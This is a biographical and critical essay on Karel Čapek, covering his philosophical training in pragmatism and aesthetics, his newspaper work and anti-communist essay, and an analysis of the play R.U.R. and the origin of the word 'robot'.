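# Karel Čapek (1890–1938): journalist, playwright and novelist

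## Early life and training in philosophy, 1890–1917

Karel Čapek (1890–1938) was a Czech journalist, playwright and novelist. Outside his own country he is best known for *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot". He trained as a philosopher before earning his living on newspapers. He was born in Malé Svatoňovice in north-eastern Bohemia, then part of Austria-Hungary. He was twenty-eight when Czechoslovakia became independent in October 1918, and he wrote nearly all his major work during the First Republic, the democratic state that followed. The republic ended with the Munich Agreement of September 1938, in which Britain, France and Italy let Germany take the country's borderlands. Čapek died on 25 December that year.

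Čapek's father was a doctor in the small town of Úpice. In 1901 Karel went to the grammar school at Hradec Králové, which expelled him in 1905 for belonging to a secret student society. He continued in Brno and, from 1907, in Prague, where his parents had moved. In 1909 he entered the Czech university there. He studied mostly German and English for the first two years, one of which he spent at the universities of Berlin and Paris, and then added philosophy, aesthetics and the history of art. A disease of the spine kept him out of the army during the First World War, but in 1932 he was still apologising to readers for being stuck in his memories of the war. In October 1917 he became an editor at the Prague daily *Národní listy*.

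### Pragmatism in a positivist's seminar

The prevailing philosophy at the university was positivism, which holds that only science, based on evidence from the senses, gives us knowledge. Its leading Czech exponent was František Krejčí, one of Čapek's teachers. According to *Karel Čapek a pragmatismus*, a lecture delivered in Brno on 2 May 1990, Krejčí wanted a unified scientific view of the world and excluded God, the soul and first causes because they could not be experienced through the senses. He thought only two kinds of philosophy were possible, positivism and idealism, and he classed pragmatism as idealism because the Americans who taught it counted religious experience as experience.

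So a student who took up pragmatism in Krejčí's seminar was choosing one of the philosophies the professor opposed. The Brno lecturer could not establish which of the two men proposed the topic. Čapek had also enrolled that semester in a lecture course on pragmatism by Edvard Beneš, later the country's foreign minister and president, and *Objektivní metoda v estetice Karla Čapka* (Váchová, 2012) treats that course as what led him to the subject. He wrote the paper for Krejčí and read it in the seminar in March 1914. He published it as a book in 1918, titled *Pragmatismus čili Filosofie praktického života* ("Pragmatism, or the Philosophy of Practical Life"), and again in 1925 with five addenda, four of them from 1918. He told readers in 1925 that he had changed nothing in the seminar paper, but that cannot be quite right, because the text reprinted in *Univerzitní studie* (1987), a posthumous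 edition of his student work, cites a book published in 1916.

Čapek traces pragmatism to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1878 that the meaning of an idea lies in the habits of action it produces. William James made this into a method for ending disputes by asking what would be different in practice if one rival opinion were true rather than the other. If nothing would be, the two opinions mean the same thing and the argument can stop.

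James then developed a theory of truth from the criticism of science. Philosophers and physicists had come to regard natural laws as approximations that sum up experience in shorthand. Scientists keep these laws because they bring known facts together and lead to new ones. James proposed that an idea's truth is its capacity to do such work. An idea becomes true as people use it and it holds up. Meanwhile, most truths are taken on trust, like banknotes that pass until somebody refuses them. In one of the 1918 addenda, Čapek explained the theory with a walker and a motorist who disagree about the best way from A to B. The walker recommends a steep mountain path and the motorist a dusty road. A pragmatist would ask which interest matters more, so someone hurrying to a rescue should take the road.

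The pragmatist definition of truth causes trouble outside physics. Religious faith, moral conviction and hope also help people to live, so by this definition they too can count as true. Čapek suspected that the pragmatists had wanted this result from the start.

His answer in the main text begins by narrowing the claim. Pragmatists, he wrote, ask how truth comes about and why we take something to be true, whereas a theory of truth normally asks what truth is. Theirs is an account of acknowledging truths (*uznání*) and leaves the knowing of them (*poznání*) where it was. He then pointed out that knowledge has often advanced by breaking loose from practical needs, against the morals of its day and the wishes of the heart. His example was close to home. Czech patriots had treasured two supposedly medieval manuscripts, which scholars later showed to be forgeries. For many practical reasons, Čapek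 remarked, it would have been better if the manuscripts had counted as genuine, but inquiry cannot bargain with usefulness, however moral the use. And if usefulness does decide even in science, then the most useful thing for science is to keep its independence, at least as an ideal. He concluded that pragmatism fails as a theory of knowledge and that its value is moral. (A pragmatist could accept the point about usefulness and give up very little. The manuscripts are the harder case.)

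Discussions of Čapek more often cite a sharper objection, that anyone who accepts the pragmatist definition must accept every comforting self-deception as true. *Karel Čapek a pragmatismus* quotes this as part of the seminar paper, joined to the verdict on the theory of knowledge, but it comes from a 1918 addendum in which Čapek immediately softens it. He says this is not the worst absurdity. If distilled water has miraculously helped a patient, a good doctor will not argue with the patient about whether it is medicine, but he will argue with a quack who sells it by the bottle, or with a theory that would pour it into everyone in all circumstances. In context, Čapek is warning against making a general rule out of consolation, and the passage is much less of a refutation than the combined quotation suggests.

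The last addendum, "Sám za sebe" ("Speaking for Myself", 1925), set out what Čapek kept from pragmatism. People had begun calling him a pragmatist, with a hint of reproach, and he accepted the label provided it meant certain things. One was distrust of big words. He observed that the idea of revolution is strangely little help when a grandmother has nothing to eat. Another was attention to ordinary reality, in which people undoubtedly eat, love, work and rest. He wanted stupidity counted among the facts along with enlightenment. He also thought God had shown a poor pragmatist temperament over Sodom, which might still be standing if He had asked for ten thousand frail but fairly good-natured people instead of ten perfectly righteous ones.

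Čapek insisted most on personal responsibility. A policeman who arrests a drunk acts in the name of the law, but he is not doing philosophy. You can give orders in the name of anything, Čapek wrote, but you can think only in your own name, and you vouch for what you assert with your whole experience and conscience. This standard is much stricter than "whatever works". Pragmatism also had a political side for him, which he had described in 1918. On the pragmatist view, truths "work" instead of ruling, and he likewise saw laws and party programmes as imperfect tools that people must keep revising in light of experience. He disliked the fashionable talk of "will" even more than the worship of reason, since someone who says a thing must be so because he wills it is harder to correct than someone who says it is reasonable.

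### The dissertation on aesthetics

Čapek's doctoral dissertation, whose title translates as "Objective Method in Aesthetics, with Regard to Visual Art", dates from 1915. He defended it that year, with Krejčí as one of the two examiners, but never published it. Reference works sometimes describe it as a study of pragmatism and date the doctorate to 1914, but that subject and date are those of the seminar paper.

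Čapek's dissertation addresses an old problem: the same picture can please one person and bore another, or please someone one day and not the next, though the picture has not changed. Philosophers had concluded that beauty lies in the viewer, and aesthetics had become a branch of psychology. Gustav Fechner and his followers looked for common ground by finding out which simple shapes most people like. Čapek replied that majority preference does not determine what is beautiful. He also thought the psychologists had left out the artist. A painter sets himself a task and carries it out on the canvas, and a viewer who recognises the picture as somebody's work finds beauty that the painter put there.

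Váchová traces, stage by stage, how Čapek gets from private pleasure to a statement about the picture. He begins with the viewer's impression, which combines the bare sensations from a pigment-covered canvas with the memories, moods and associations the viewer brings to it. Some of these belong to the picture and others lead the viewer away from it. As soon as he tries to say what is in front of him, he starts to separate the two kinds and so begins to move from his impression towards the object.

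For Čapek, the judgement "This is beautiful" remains personal, and he does not ask anyone else to share it. He separates objectivity from general agreement, though philosophers after Kant had tended to treat them as the same thing. A thousand people who like a statue have made a thousand personal judgements. A judgement becomes more objective as it specifies the work more fully and correctly, even if only one person makes it.

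Čapek treats value in much the same way. It depends on what a person desires and enjoys, so it is relative to that person. But the enjoyment attaches to formal features of the work, which another viewer can find whether or not he enjoys them. In the last stage, understanding, the viewer returns to the work repeatedly, checking and correcting his findings against it, until he grasps how its parts fit together. He may then compare it with other works and form general concepts, though for Čapek these are only a means of seeing the single work better.

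Čapek did not claim to have founded a new science. Art historians such as Heinrich Wölfflin and Alois Riegl were already doing this kind of analysis, and he wanted it recognised as part of aesthetics. Historians study what caused a work and its place in a development, while aesthetic study keeps to what the work itself contains. He concluded that our understanding of art progresses, but art itself and our enjoyment of it do not.

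Čapek acknowledges that the method is limited, because only someone's experience of beauty connects the formal features with value. Patient looking can therefore establish what is in a picture and how it is put together, but it cannot prove to an unmoved viewer that the picture is beautiful.

### Was he a pragmatist, or a relativist?

Váchová reports that the philosopher Josef Král, in his 1937 history of Czechoslovak philosophy, placed Čapek under "social pragmatism" and considered him the movement's most faithful follower among Czech philosophers. Other Czechs, including Emanuel Rádl and Karel Vorovka, also defended pragmatism, but according to Váchová's earlier thesis, *Pragmatické momenty v disertační práci Karla Čapka* (2010), most of them misread it to some degree and used it as a step towards another philosophy.

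Rádl considered Čapek a positivist. *Karel Čapek a pragmatismus* comes closer to Rádl's view than to Král's, placing Čapek between positivism and critical realism, the view that a world exists independently of us and that we know it imperfectly. Its main reason is that Čapek rejected the pragmatist theory of truth, in the seminar paper and everywhere else. It adds that Čapek always let reason decide, since he reviewed Czech irrationalists, including Klíma, with sympathy but disagreed with them.

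Váchová considers whether Čapek's dissertation was pragmatist by comparing it with John Dewey's *Art as Experience*. Dewey's book appeared only in 1934, so she looks for similarities rather than influence. She finds that Čapek, like Dewey, treats beauty as an event involving both viewer and object, and understanding as a process. But Čapek also separates sensation from association and passive enjoyment from active judgement, and Dewey spent much of his career trying to overcome such divisions. She concludes that Čapek's theory has pragmatist elements but is not pragmatist.

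Most of this disagreement is about what "pragmatist" means. Čapek did not hold James's theory of truth, but he accepted the word in print, on his own terms, for a way of approaching questions. He added that this was a method and not yet a philosophy. He later applied the word just as freely to President Masaryk, in whom he saw a specifically "Czech pragmatism".

The more damaging charge against Čapek was relativism. Critics used the word disparagingly for his view that every person's knowledge is partial and no doctrine holds the whole truth. He replied in "O relativismu" ("On Relativism"), published in the weekly *Přítomnost* on 18 February 1926. He argued that calling a particular thing relative reports a fact about it, and is no more relativist than his remark that the pad he was writing on was green and covered with blots. Things have real relations to one another and to people, he argued,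 and anyone who attends to those relations is not free to say what he likes. *Karel Čapek a pragmatismus* interprets the essay as expressing a duty to keep learning, since what we know so far is incomplete and perhaps wrong in places, and adds that this is evidently all Čapek's relativism amounts to.

That seems too quick. The 1918 addendum on relativism ends by calling pragmatism unlimited in its relativism, which Čapek meant as praise. In 1934, in another *Přítomnost* essay that the lecturer also quotes, he called valuation incurably relative: caterpillars are good for the next generation of butterflies and bad for the man who grows cabbages. He feared that people would never agree on values because nobody gives up the right to his own, whereas nobody asks whether we like the Copernican system. This is close to the dissertation's position nineteen years before, that people can share knowledge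 but their values remain their own. A critic asking which values bind everyone had a real complaint that the green writing pad does not resolve.

Čapek gave a better answer in the 1925 addendum, where he proposed discussing particular cases in such quarrels. He wrote that an atheist and a believer will hardly agree about the glory of God in the highest, but they may well agree that a certain suffering has to be put right.

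## Newspaper work and the case against communism

Čapek earned his living as a journalist, writing about particular cases. In an autumn 1931 interview, he told the poet Vilém Závada that he considered himself a journalist and took the work as seriously as literature. Poláček (2003) reports in *Novinář Karel Čapek* ("Karel Čapek the Newspaperman") that Čapek wrote for nearly a hundred newspapers, magazines and anthologies, and that journalism fills half of the twenty-four-volume edition of his works.

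### From *Národní listy* to *Lidové noviny*

Karel and his older brother Josef, a painter and writer, joined the newspaper *Národní listy* on 22 October 1917. Karel edited the feuilletons, or light essays, with the poet Viktor Dyk. He reviewed books, plays and exhibitions, and in 1918 he wrote fifty-two Sunday pieces about words that people use without thinking. In the piece on "duty", he imagined a high official ordering you to stand on a street corner in central Prague and hit every passer-by with a stick. He wrote that you would do it with a child's clear conscience, and that you would not need the threat of punishment if the post came with a good salary, promotion and a pension.

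The brothers changed papers because *Národní listy* was turning against President Masaryk. Karel could not go along with this and left after a clash with the board. Eduard Bass, who wrote for *Lidové noviny*, had half-jokingly invited them both to join the paper. Karel telephoned on New Year's Eve 1920 to accept, and the head of the Prague office got the editor's agreement from Brno that same night. They started on 1 April 1921, and Karel stayed until he died.

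*Lidové noviny* was a twice-daily Brno paper founded in 1893 by the lawyer Adolf Stránský. Arnošt Heinrich, its editor when the Čapeks joined, was glad to be away from the capital and recruited writers and scholars in both Brno and Prague. The management bought a rail trolley to get the morning edition to Prague (Soldán 1987, *Lidové noviny*). The paper was liberal and democratic. It supported Masaryk and later Beneš, and reportedly received money from the Castle, the informal political network around Masaryk. From 1925 to 1928 it was the declared organ of the National Labour Party, a small party founded by Stránský's son Jaroslav. Čapek worked on the party's election manifesto and stood as a candidate for it in Prague (Poláček 2022, *Karel Čapek a Brno*).

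The communist journalist Vojtěch Dolejší later called the paper's impartiality a pretence. Soldán, though himself publishing under communist rule, thought this too simple, because the editors held different political views and the owner could not steer all the outside contributors. Still, Čapek had left a paper hostile to the president for one friendly to him. He also gained freedom in his daily work. He chose his own subjects, mostly wrote without being asked, and sometimes had four or five pieces in one issue, several of them unsigned.

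### How the columns work

Čapek's characteristic form was the *sloupek*, a short column that *Lidové noviny* introduced in 1920, and he wrote more than five hundred of them. He defined a column as not long enough to be boring and not boring enough to be called an article. He usually began with something he had seen or handled, considered it from several angles and ended with a general point.

His leading articles are longer but follow the same pattern. A good example is "Betlém" (1924), which he included in the collection *O věcech obecných čili zóon politikon* (1932, reissued 1991). The title means both Bethlehem and a Christmas crib, and he starts from the crib in the church of one's childhood. Children loved it, he suggests, because everything in it was so small, and figures five metres tall would have frightened them. He then turns to the country, where a traveller coming home sees low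 hills, little square fields and cottages among the plum trees, and sighs that it is just like a crib. Yet Czechs complain about living in a small place and plan government offices on a five-metre or hundred-million scale.

Čapek then observes that Czechs use diminutives for whatever they love, much as the English say "dear old". Nobody has a pet name for a ministry, so the ministry gets a building of gloomy and terrible size. He then turns to money. Bethlehem received fifty poor shepherds in an old stable, and they came for nothing, unlike a fifty-member delegation that the shepherds would have had to pay for. The country will never be a great power, he writes, but it will probably be a small part of some European or world order, where it will need people who know how to do things. He thinks it matters less if the crib is too small for the three kings than if the shepherds have no roof and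 no food.

Čapek's comparison proves nothing about buildings, because a ministry needs room for its clerks and he names no office and gives no costs. His serious argument, that a state busy with palaces never gets round to housing, takes up a few lines near the end. By then, a reader who has been smiling at the ox and the ass is already half persuaded.

Čapek persuaded readers largely through his language. He drew on popular speech, avoided stock phrases and piled up synonyms. In a column praising idleness, he lists fifteen verbs for the things an idle person is free of and then says he no longer knows how to put it. The novelist Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, calls his Czech simple and precise, and rich enough to have influenced a significant part of the next generation of writers and journalists. Klíma's biography of Čapek goes further and credits him with bringing written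 Czech closer to the language people spoke. This may give him too much credit, since Jaroslav Hašek was putting the vulgar speech of the people into *The Good Soldier Schweik* in the same years, though Čapek had the advantage of writing for a daily paper.

He also published all his travel letters from Italy, England, Spain, Holland and Scandinavia in the paper before making them into books. The English letters came from a tour in the summer of 1924 and included his own comic sketches. According to The Public Domain Review's *Karel Čapek's Letters from England (1925)*, the published English letters are jaunty, while the private letters he sent home at the time are full of doubt about himself as a writer. He also drew on his trips for his political articles. In 1925 he wrote that his biggest surprise in England was that the railways had no guards' huts, apparently because nobody expected anyone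 to unscrew the rails. He took this to show how much a state depends on people trusting one another.

*Lidové noviny* also serialised his fiction. For two novels, *Továrna na absolutno* (1922) and *Válka s Mloky* (1936), he developed what Poláček calls the novel-feuilleton, a series of fairly independent episodes that suited readers who might miss a day.

Klíma connects all this labour with Masaryk's idea that democracy rests on work, and sees journalism as Čapek's share of it. In 1934 Čapek wrote that it mattered immensely to a people whether its newspapers were made well and responsibly, or badly and by culturally and morally debased means. In a column that January he compared the job to baking bread for everyone, which he preferred to mixing "cultural cocktails" for one café table. In a 1937 booklet he called newspapers a little cynical, often superficial and always ephemeral, but added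 that if he were born again he would probably let himself be talked into working for them once more.

### "Why I Am Not a Communist"

At the end of 1924, Ferdinand Peroutka's political weekly *Přítomnost* began a series in which contributors explained why they were not communists. *Zašto nisam komunista* (Čapek, Peroutka et al., 2019), a Serbian edition of the series, includes the note that introduced it. According to the note, a communist had turned up among several non-communists, who all found themselves making excuses to him and decided that each should write down his reasons. Eleven people did, including Josef Čapek and Peroutka. Karel's essay came first and is dated 4 December.

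The communists replied quickly, and *Proč nejsem komunistou* (Hořec 1990), a reissue of the whole survey, includes three of their responses. The party daily *Rudé právo* printed "Omyly Karla Čapka" ("Karel Čapek's Errors") by the poet Josef Hora on 7 December and "Why Are They Not Communists?" by the novelist Ivan Olbracht on New Year's Day. The poet S. K. Neumann followed in February in *Reflektor*, the magazine he edited. Neumann had been a friend and mentor of the Čapek brothers before the war, and Karel had written a foreword for one of his books. Neumann joined the Communist Party in 1921. In January 1925, a few weeks before Neumann's reply, Karel published a criticism of two issues of *Reflektor* in *Lidové noviny*.

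The dispute over communism was partly among people who knew each other, and Čapek writes *Proč nejsem komunistou* ("Why I Am Not a Communist") as if to acquaintances. He says he is not a communist "because I am on the side of the poor." He admits that being one would be easier, since he would know what to think and what to hate.

Čapek objects that communists want to rule first and help the poor afterwards, when the poor need help now. He writes that wherever he travelled, he ran from the palaces and museums to see how the poor lived, and could only watch helplessly. Communists, he says, promise these people a new social order in two years, or in twenty, and he asks how anyone can calmly accept that they will live like this for two more months of winter, or even two more days. He also says that a bourgeoisie that cannot or will not help is alien to him, and he blames everyone who stands over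 misery, whether they have their hands in their pockets or are holding a flag.

This establishes that a coming revolution is no reason to withhold help today, but not that helping today is a reason to reject revolution. A communist who also ran a soup kitchen could agree with it. Čapek's better argument is about risk. A poor man who loses anything loses his last crust, he argues, so it is wrong to say that the poor have nothing to lose. Wars and currency crises hit them first and hardest. Anyone who wants to shake the world, he writes, should look afterwards at whom it has buried. A revolutionary who wants to answer him has to explain who will go hungry during the change and for how long.

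Čapek also argues that the poor are not a class but the people every class has discarded. Unlike workers, who can help one another in their struggle, even a thousand paupers cannot get one pauper a piece of bread. He sees misery as a misfortune with a different history in each case, so responding to it is a moral task rather than a social one. If society were overturned, he believes, the poor would fall to the bottom again. He distrusts talk of the masses for the same reason. He says that nobody seriously thinks they will rule and that their leaders use them as material. He would respect a communist who admitted to a worker that he would have to obey and keep quiet, as he does in the factory, and might end up no better off, even if the world became more just.

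The essay is weakest here. A closing factory puts hundreds of people out of work on the same day, for the same reason, and studying their separate lives will not reveal that reason. Čapek's own evidence also counts against his argument. To show that the society of his day could do something for the poor, he cites the protection it had introduced for the unemployed, the old and the sick. Such schemes work because lawmakers treat unemployment as a common condition instead of asking about each man's story. They are a social answer, and he was right to be pleased with them.

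Klíma reports that radical critics charged Čapek with taking away people's right to act against social injustice by denying them the right to generalise. A later attack from the left, *Kdo nejde s námi…* ("Who Does Not Go with Us…"), portrays him as hiding among his geraniums and refusing to see the terrible wrongs that the bourgeoisie committed in his own country. That is false as a description of the 1924 essay, in which he saw the misery and said who was failing to relieve it. But he did not ask who gained from it, so the essay does not answer critics who thought that somebody was profiting from low wages and high rents.

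Čapek argues that generalisation ought to sum up experience but instead tries to replace it. He writes that the trees in a forest people call black are really red and green, because they are ordinary pines and spruces. He would send a man who says he hates Germans to live among them for a month, then ask whether he wants to strangle the old woman who sells him matches. In the communist papers he finds nothing about the world except that it is thoroughly wretched, which he calls rather little for anyone who does not think narrowness the summit of knowledge.

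Čapek ended hundreds of columns on a general point, so he could hardly object to generalising as such, and he does it often in this essay. The poet Jiří Wolker had written that he saw hatred at the bottom of the poor man's heart. Čapek answers that he sees a wonderful cheerfulness there. He says that bricklayers joke more than builders do, and that the person singing in a house is more likely to be the maid than her mistress. Of every ten people who give a beggar a coin, he says, seven are close to poverty themselves and the other three are women. A communist would conclude that the bourgeois has a hard heart, but Čapek prefers to conclude that the proletarian has a soft one. The two conclusions are compatible, and if his count is right, it is evidence for both.

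The charge that Čapek idealised the little man is fair here. His cheerful maid is as much a type as Wolker's hater, and he gives communism a single psychology, which he diagnoses as "pathological negativism". Hora remembered something much less gloomy. In his later *Literatura a politika*, he wrote that for many of the writers who joined, communism had been a new view of the world and a socialism of deeds, with the heroism of a young class in it. Hora had by then left the party himself, as he says in *Odpověď Teigovi*, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it.

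Čapek also concedes more about class than his critics allowed. He says he had judged the bourgeoisie so harshly that people accused him of dirty pessimism. He defends the present world because the poor live in it too, as do the people in the middle who sustain most of its culture. If the workers offered to take over that world with all its values and manage it, he might agree to try it. He would not accept this from those who wanted to throw out all "bourgeois culture" first.

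Čapek says he is no old maid who crosses herself at the word "violence", and that he would sometimes enjoy thrashing a man who lies. But he thinks a decent person cannot side with whoever is making the threats, and says that if the middle class began calling for workers to be hanged, he would run to help the workers. The wording of his complaint differs between versions. In the Serbian edition, translated from *Přítomnost*, he objects that the agitator wants to arm the proletariat but not the grocers and bank directors, which he calls a breach of fair play. In the Czech text that now circulates, he condemns anyone who calls for shooting and hanging. The Czech version is much stronger, because arming everybody would satisfy the complaint in the Serbian one. He does not discuss in either version the force that a state already uses to protect property, which a communist would have raised at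 once.

He then turns to the word "relativist", which people were already using against him. He says he tries to understand everyone and, with a little patience, generally can, because people of every colour and faith share some logic and some values, such as love, humour and a good appetite. He understands the communists' ideals, but not how anyone can think that shooting people is sometimes no more serious than killing cockroaches. This position is firmer than much of what he wrote about relativism elsewhere, and it at least begins to answer the critic who asked which values bind everyone.

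A reviewer for Strange Horizons admired the essay's "understated, clinical efficiency". That is an odd description, because Čapek calls himself as sentimental as any housemaid and thinks nobody would hand his neighbour a glass of water without sentiment. Klíma, who was living in Czechoslovakia half a century after Čapek's death, thought the violent upheavals there had proved Čapek right. The upheavals are strong evidence for his view of revolutionary violence, but they don't show whether kindness and piecemeal reform could have fed the people he saw in 1924.

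In "O politice" ("On Politics", 1925) Čapek came closer to saying what a non-communist should do. He argued that every useful job is political, and that a shoemaker serves the public good mainly by making good shoes. He also thought that anyone who talks about socialism should limit what he consumes, if he has anything to spare. He had visited a small town that had held a public meeting about the papal nuncio but, as far as he knew, never one about its water supply. He complained that Czechs leave everything to the authorities, from a dry branch on the road to a beggar woman starving in a ditch. He was right that a passer-by can kick the branch aside and feed the woman that evening, but she will be hungry again next week, and it was the authorities who had provided the insurance he had praised a few months earlier.

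## Plays and novels, alone and with Josef

Karel and Josef Čapek wrote together long before they were newspaper colleagues. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Čapek, Karel*, Karel wrote almost everything with his brother from 1908 until the war, and they often signed it "Bratří Čapkové", the Brothers Čapek. They collected early stories in *Zářivé hlubiny* (1916), whose title story is about a supposedly unsinkable ship, and *Krakonošova zahrada* (1918). Klíma finds wit and a gift for language in this early prose, but not yet the later philosophy or anxious fantasy, which he attributes to the war. The brothers drafted most of *Loupežník* ("The Robber"), a comedy of young love, in Paris in 1911. Karel finished it alone eight years later, and the National Theatre in Prague staged it in March 1920, as Holý (2018) recounts in *Karel Čapek*.

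Karel and Josef wrote two more plays together. In *The Insect Play* (*Ze života hmyzu*, 1921), butterflies flirt and ants go to war much as people do. In *Adam the Creator* (*Adam stvořitel*, 1927), a man who has destroyed the world has to make another, and the new one is no better. The SF Encyclopedia admires *The Insect Play* and considers *Adam* less successful. Josef also designed the cover for the first edition of *R.U.R.* and for many later ones, as well as the costumes for its Prague production.

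Josef's best-known contribution is the word "robot". Karel told readers of *Lidové noviny* on 24 December 1933 that he had not invented it himself. In his account, translated in Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022), he had just had the idea for a play and rushed to tell Josef, who was at his easel. Josef told him to write it and went on painting with a brush in his mouth, an indifference that Karel found quite insulting. Karel then said he didn't know what to call his artificial workers. He had thought of *laboři*, from the Latin for work, but didn't much like it. "Then call them Roboti," Josef muttered.

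Dictionaries usually derive the word from *robota*, which once meant the days of work that serfs owed their lords. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, points out that Karel's account of the word's origin does not mention *robota*, and that Josef may simply have been replacing a Latin root with a Slavic one. Bolton also quotes a book review from May 1920 in which Karel mentioned *robota* alongside subjugation and slavery, and described machines as iron slaves that had made human slaves unnecessary. By Holý's dating, Karel had finished the play a month earlier, so the review is no evidence of where Josef got the word, though it is good evidence of what Karel associated with it.

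### *R.U.R.*

Karel wrote *R.U.R.* alone, and most of his later fantastical works follow its pattern. Somebody invents something that ought to free people or make them rich. Factories mass-produce it, everybody finds a use for it, and nobody feels responsible for the result until it is too late.

The play is set on a remote island, in the factory of Rossum's Universal Robots. Its general manager, Harry Domin, explains the firm's history to a visitor, Helena Glory. In the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), old Rossum was a physiologist who discovered a substance that behaved like living matter. He wanted to prove that God was unnecessary, so he tried to copy a human being down to the last organ. After ten years he had produced something that lived for three days. His nephew, an engineer, thought this absurd. He thought that a man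 likes to play the piano and go for walks but a worker needs to do neither, so he left out everything that did not contribute to work. Domin tells Helena that the best worker is the cheapest one, not the honest and hard-working one she suggests.

The figures support Domin. A Robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour. Bread has fallen to two cents a pound. Alquist, the head of the building department, says that all the workers in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees, but promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist objects that there was "something good in service and something great in humility". Domin replies that nobody who sets out to transform the world can take such losses into account.

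The scene is odd because Domin has the better argument. Alquist defends toil against a plan to abolish hunger, but he gives no reason why a bricklayer should find virtue in weariness. Klíma treats him as the spokesman for patient, modest work against grand designs, and Alquist does say later that laying one brick is better than drawing up plans that are too big. But he lays his bricks for the factory. Alquist shows that a man can do honest work for years for a firm that is ruining everyone, a possibility that Čapek's later praise of the good shoemaker leaves out.

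In an early sign of trouble, a Robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and send the Robot to the stamping mill, though Helena thinks it is the soul. Robots that feel nothing also keep breaking their fingers in the machinery, so Dr. Gall, the head of research, is developing nerves for pain to reduce damage to the stock. A reviewer in The Spectator (1923) saw this as the beginning of the end, since pain brings some sort of consciousness.

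Ten years later, Helena is Domin's wife. Women have stopped having children, and governments have armed the Robots and sent them to war. Gall has secretly altered a few hundred Robots to be more like people, because Helena asked him to and he is in love with her. One of them, Radius, works in the library and has begun smashing statues. He tells Helena that he won't work for people who only give orders, and that he wants to be their master. She saves him from the stamping mill. He later leads a revolt whose manifesto orders the Robots of the world to exterminate mankind.

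Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, reads Radius through Hegel's account of master and slave. A master needs someone to acknowledge him, so Radius defeats himself by killing everyone who could. She also compares him with the communists in Čapek's 1924 essay, who according to Čapek offered power (*moc*) when the poor needed help (*pomoc*). The comparison fits Radius's ambition better than his complaint, since the Robots do all the work and nobody on the island has an answer to that.

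No one will stop production either. Gall says that every industrialist keeps ordering Robots without restraint and that nothing can be done. While the Robots surround the house, Domin insists that ending the servitude of labour was not an evil dream. Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) reprints the exchange, in which Alquist replies that neither of the Rossums had that dream and that the shareholders dream of dividends. Alquist recognises who profits from the Robots, a question that Čapek's essay against communism passed over four years later.

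Helena burns old Rossum's manuscript, the only instructions for making Robots. She hopes to halt production, and does not know that Domin means to trade the manuscript for their lives. The men have kept the danger from her because, as Domin says, such things are not for her. In February 1921 the writer Marie Majerová complained about this kind of chivalry, which pampers a woman, hides the true state of affairs from her and ignores what goes on in her mind. The plot supports Majerová's complaint, since the men lose the only thing they could bargain with because they kept Helena uninformed.

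The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They wear out after about twenty years and cannot reproduce. Their leader, Damon, orders Alquist to dissect living Robots to learn how to make more, and is appalled when Alquist picks him. On the table he stammers that he wants to live. Alquist then threatens to dissect another Robot, also called Helena, and her companion Primus offers to take her place. When she does the same for him, Alquist understands that they are in love. He names them Adam and Eve and sends them out into the world.

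Čapek leaves it to God how two Robots built without the means to reproduce will have children. Holý reports that Čapek added these love scenes to an earlier ending, in which the business manager Busman offers the Robots the manuscript in return for freedom. The critic A. M. Píša complained that Čapek had used faith and hope to cover up his problem. Čapek had doubts himself. He told Olga Scheinpflugová, whom he later married, that he had been unwell and had searched almost convulsively (*křečovitě*) for some resolution in love.

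Kinyon defends the ending as darker than Čapek realised. Alquist recites God's command to rule over every living thing, and the Czech verb for "rule" shares its root with *pán*, the master that Radius wanted to be. But Alquist is quoting Genesis as a blessing, and Čapek's letter suggests that he meant it as one. Píša's reading was more accurate. Early English-speaking audiences could hardly judge the ending, because Selver's version removed Damon and stopped before Alquist's last speech.

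### What Čapek said he meant

*R.U.R.* came out as a book in November 1920 and premiered twice. When the National Theatre postponed its production, an amateur company in Hradec Králové, where Čapek had gone to school, ignored instructions to wait and performed the play on 2 January 1921. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own*, the National Theatre's administrators fined the amateurs heavily. The National Theatre's own production opened on 25 January, the only date given in the SF Encyclopedia. People queued for tickets from six in the morning. In the communist daily *Rudé právo*, Arnošt Dvořák called the play brilliant kitsch that would soon appear in German, perhaps even English, and tour the theatres of Europe in triumph. The play did travel, with 184 performances in New York from 1922 and a London production in 1923.

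On 21 June 1923 the St Martin's Theatre in London held a public debate about the play's meaning. The Spectator reported that G. K. Chesterton thought it was about industry and capitalism, while Commander Kenworthy found lessons in it on the madness of war. Bernard Shaw told the audience that they were all Robots. Čapek replied in the *Saturday Review* that he had been much more interested in men than in Robots. Seton Hill University's *RUR* interprets this remark as a protest against the attention critics paid to one of his devices.

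Čapek said he had wanted to write a comedy partly of science and partly of truth. Delahoyde, in *Karel Čapek*, quotes his account of the scientific half, in which old Rossum stands for nineteenth-century materialism and young Rossum for the modern scientist, who wants to manufacture rather than to prove anything. "Those who think to master the industry are themselves mastered by it," Čapek wrote. The factory has to go on making robots because they are a war industry.

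The comedy of truth is harder to find on stage. In 1922 Čapek wrote that everyone in *R.U.R.* is right, including Domin, Busman, Alquist and the Robots, and that each suffers tragically for his truth. This is a very clear example of what critics called his relativism. Holý disagrees, arguing that Čapek gives Alquist, Helena and the old nurse Nána more weight than the technocrats. The plot partly supports him, since Alquist is the only human to survive, but Helena and Nána die with the rest.

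Čapek returned to his Robots on 9 June 1935, after reading about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world. In the column, which appeared in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), he rejects "with outright horror" the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in their cogwheels. His own Robots came from chemistry, as he had been thinking of enzymes, hormones and emulsions that behave in some ways like living matter. Out of respect for life, he did not have Rossum make a living cell in a test tube, and instead imagined another substance that life might have used if it had taken a different path. He admits that he needed considerable inaccuracy and mysticism to give the Robots souls. He says he had wanted to protest against the mechanical superstition of his time, but the world preferred robots made of tin.

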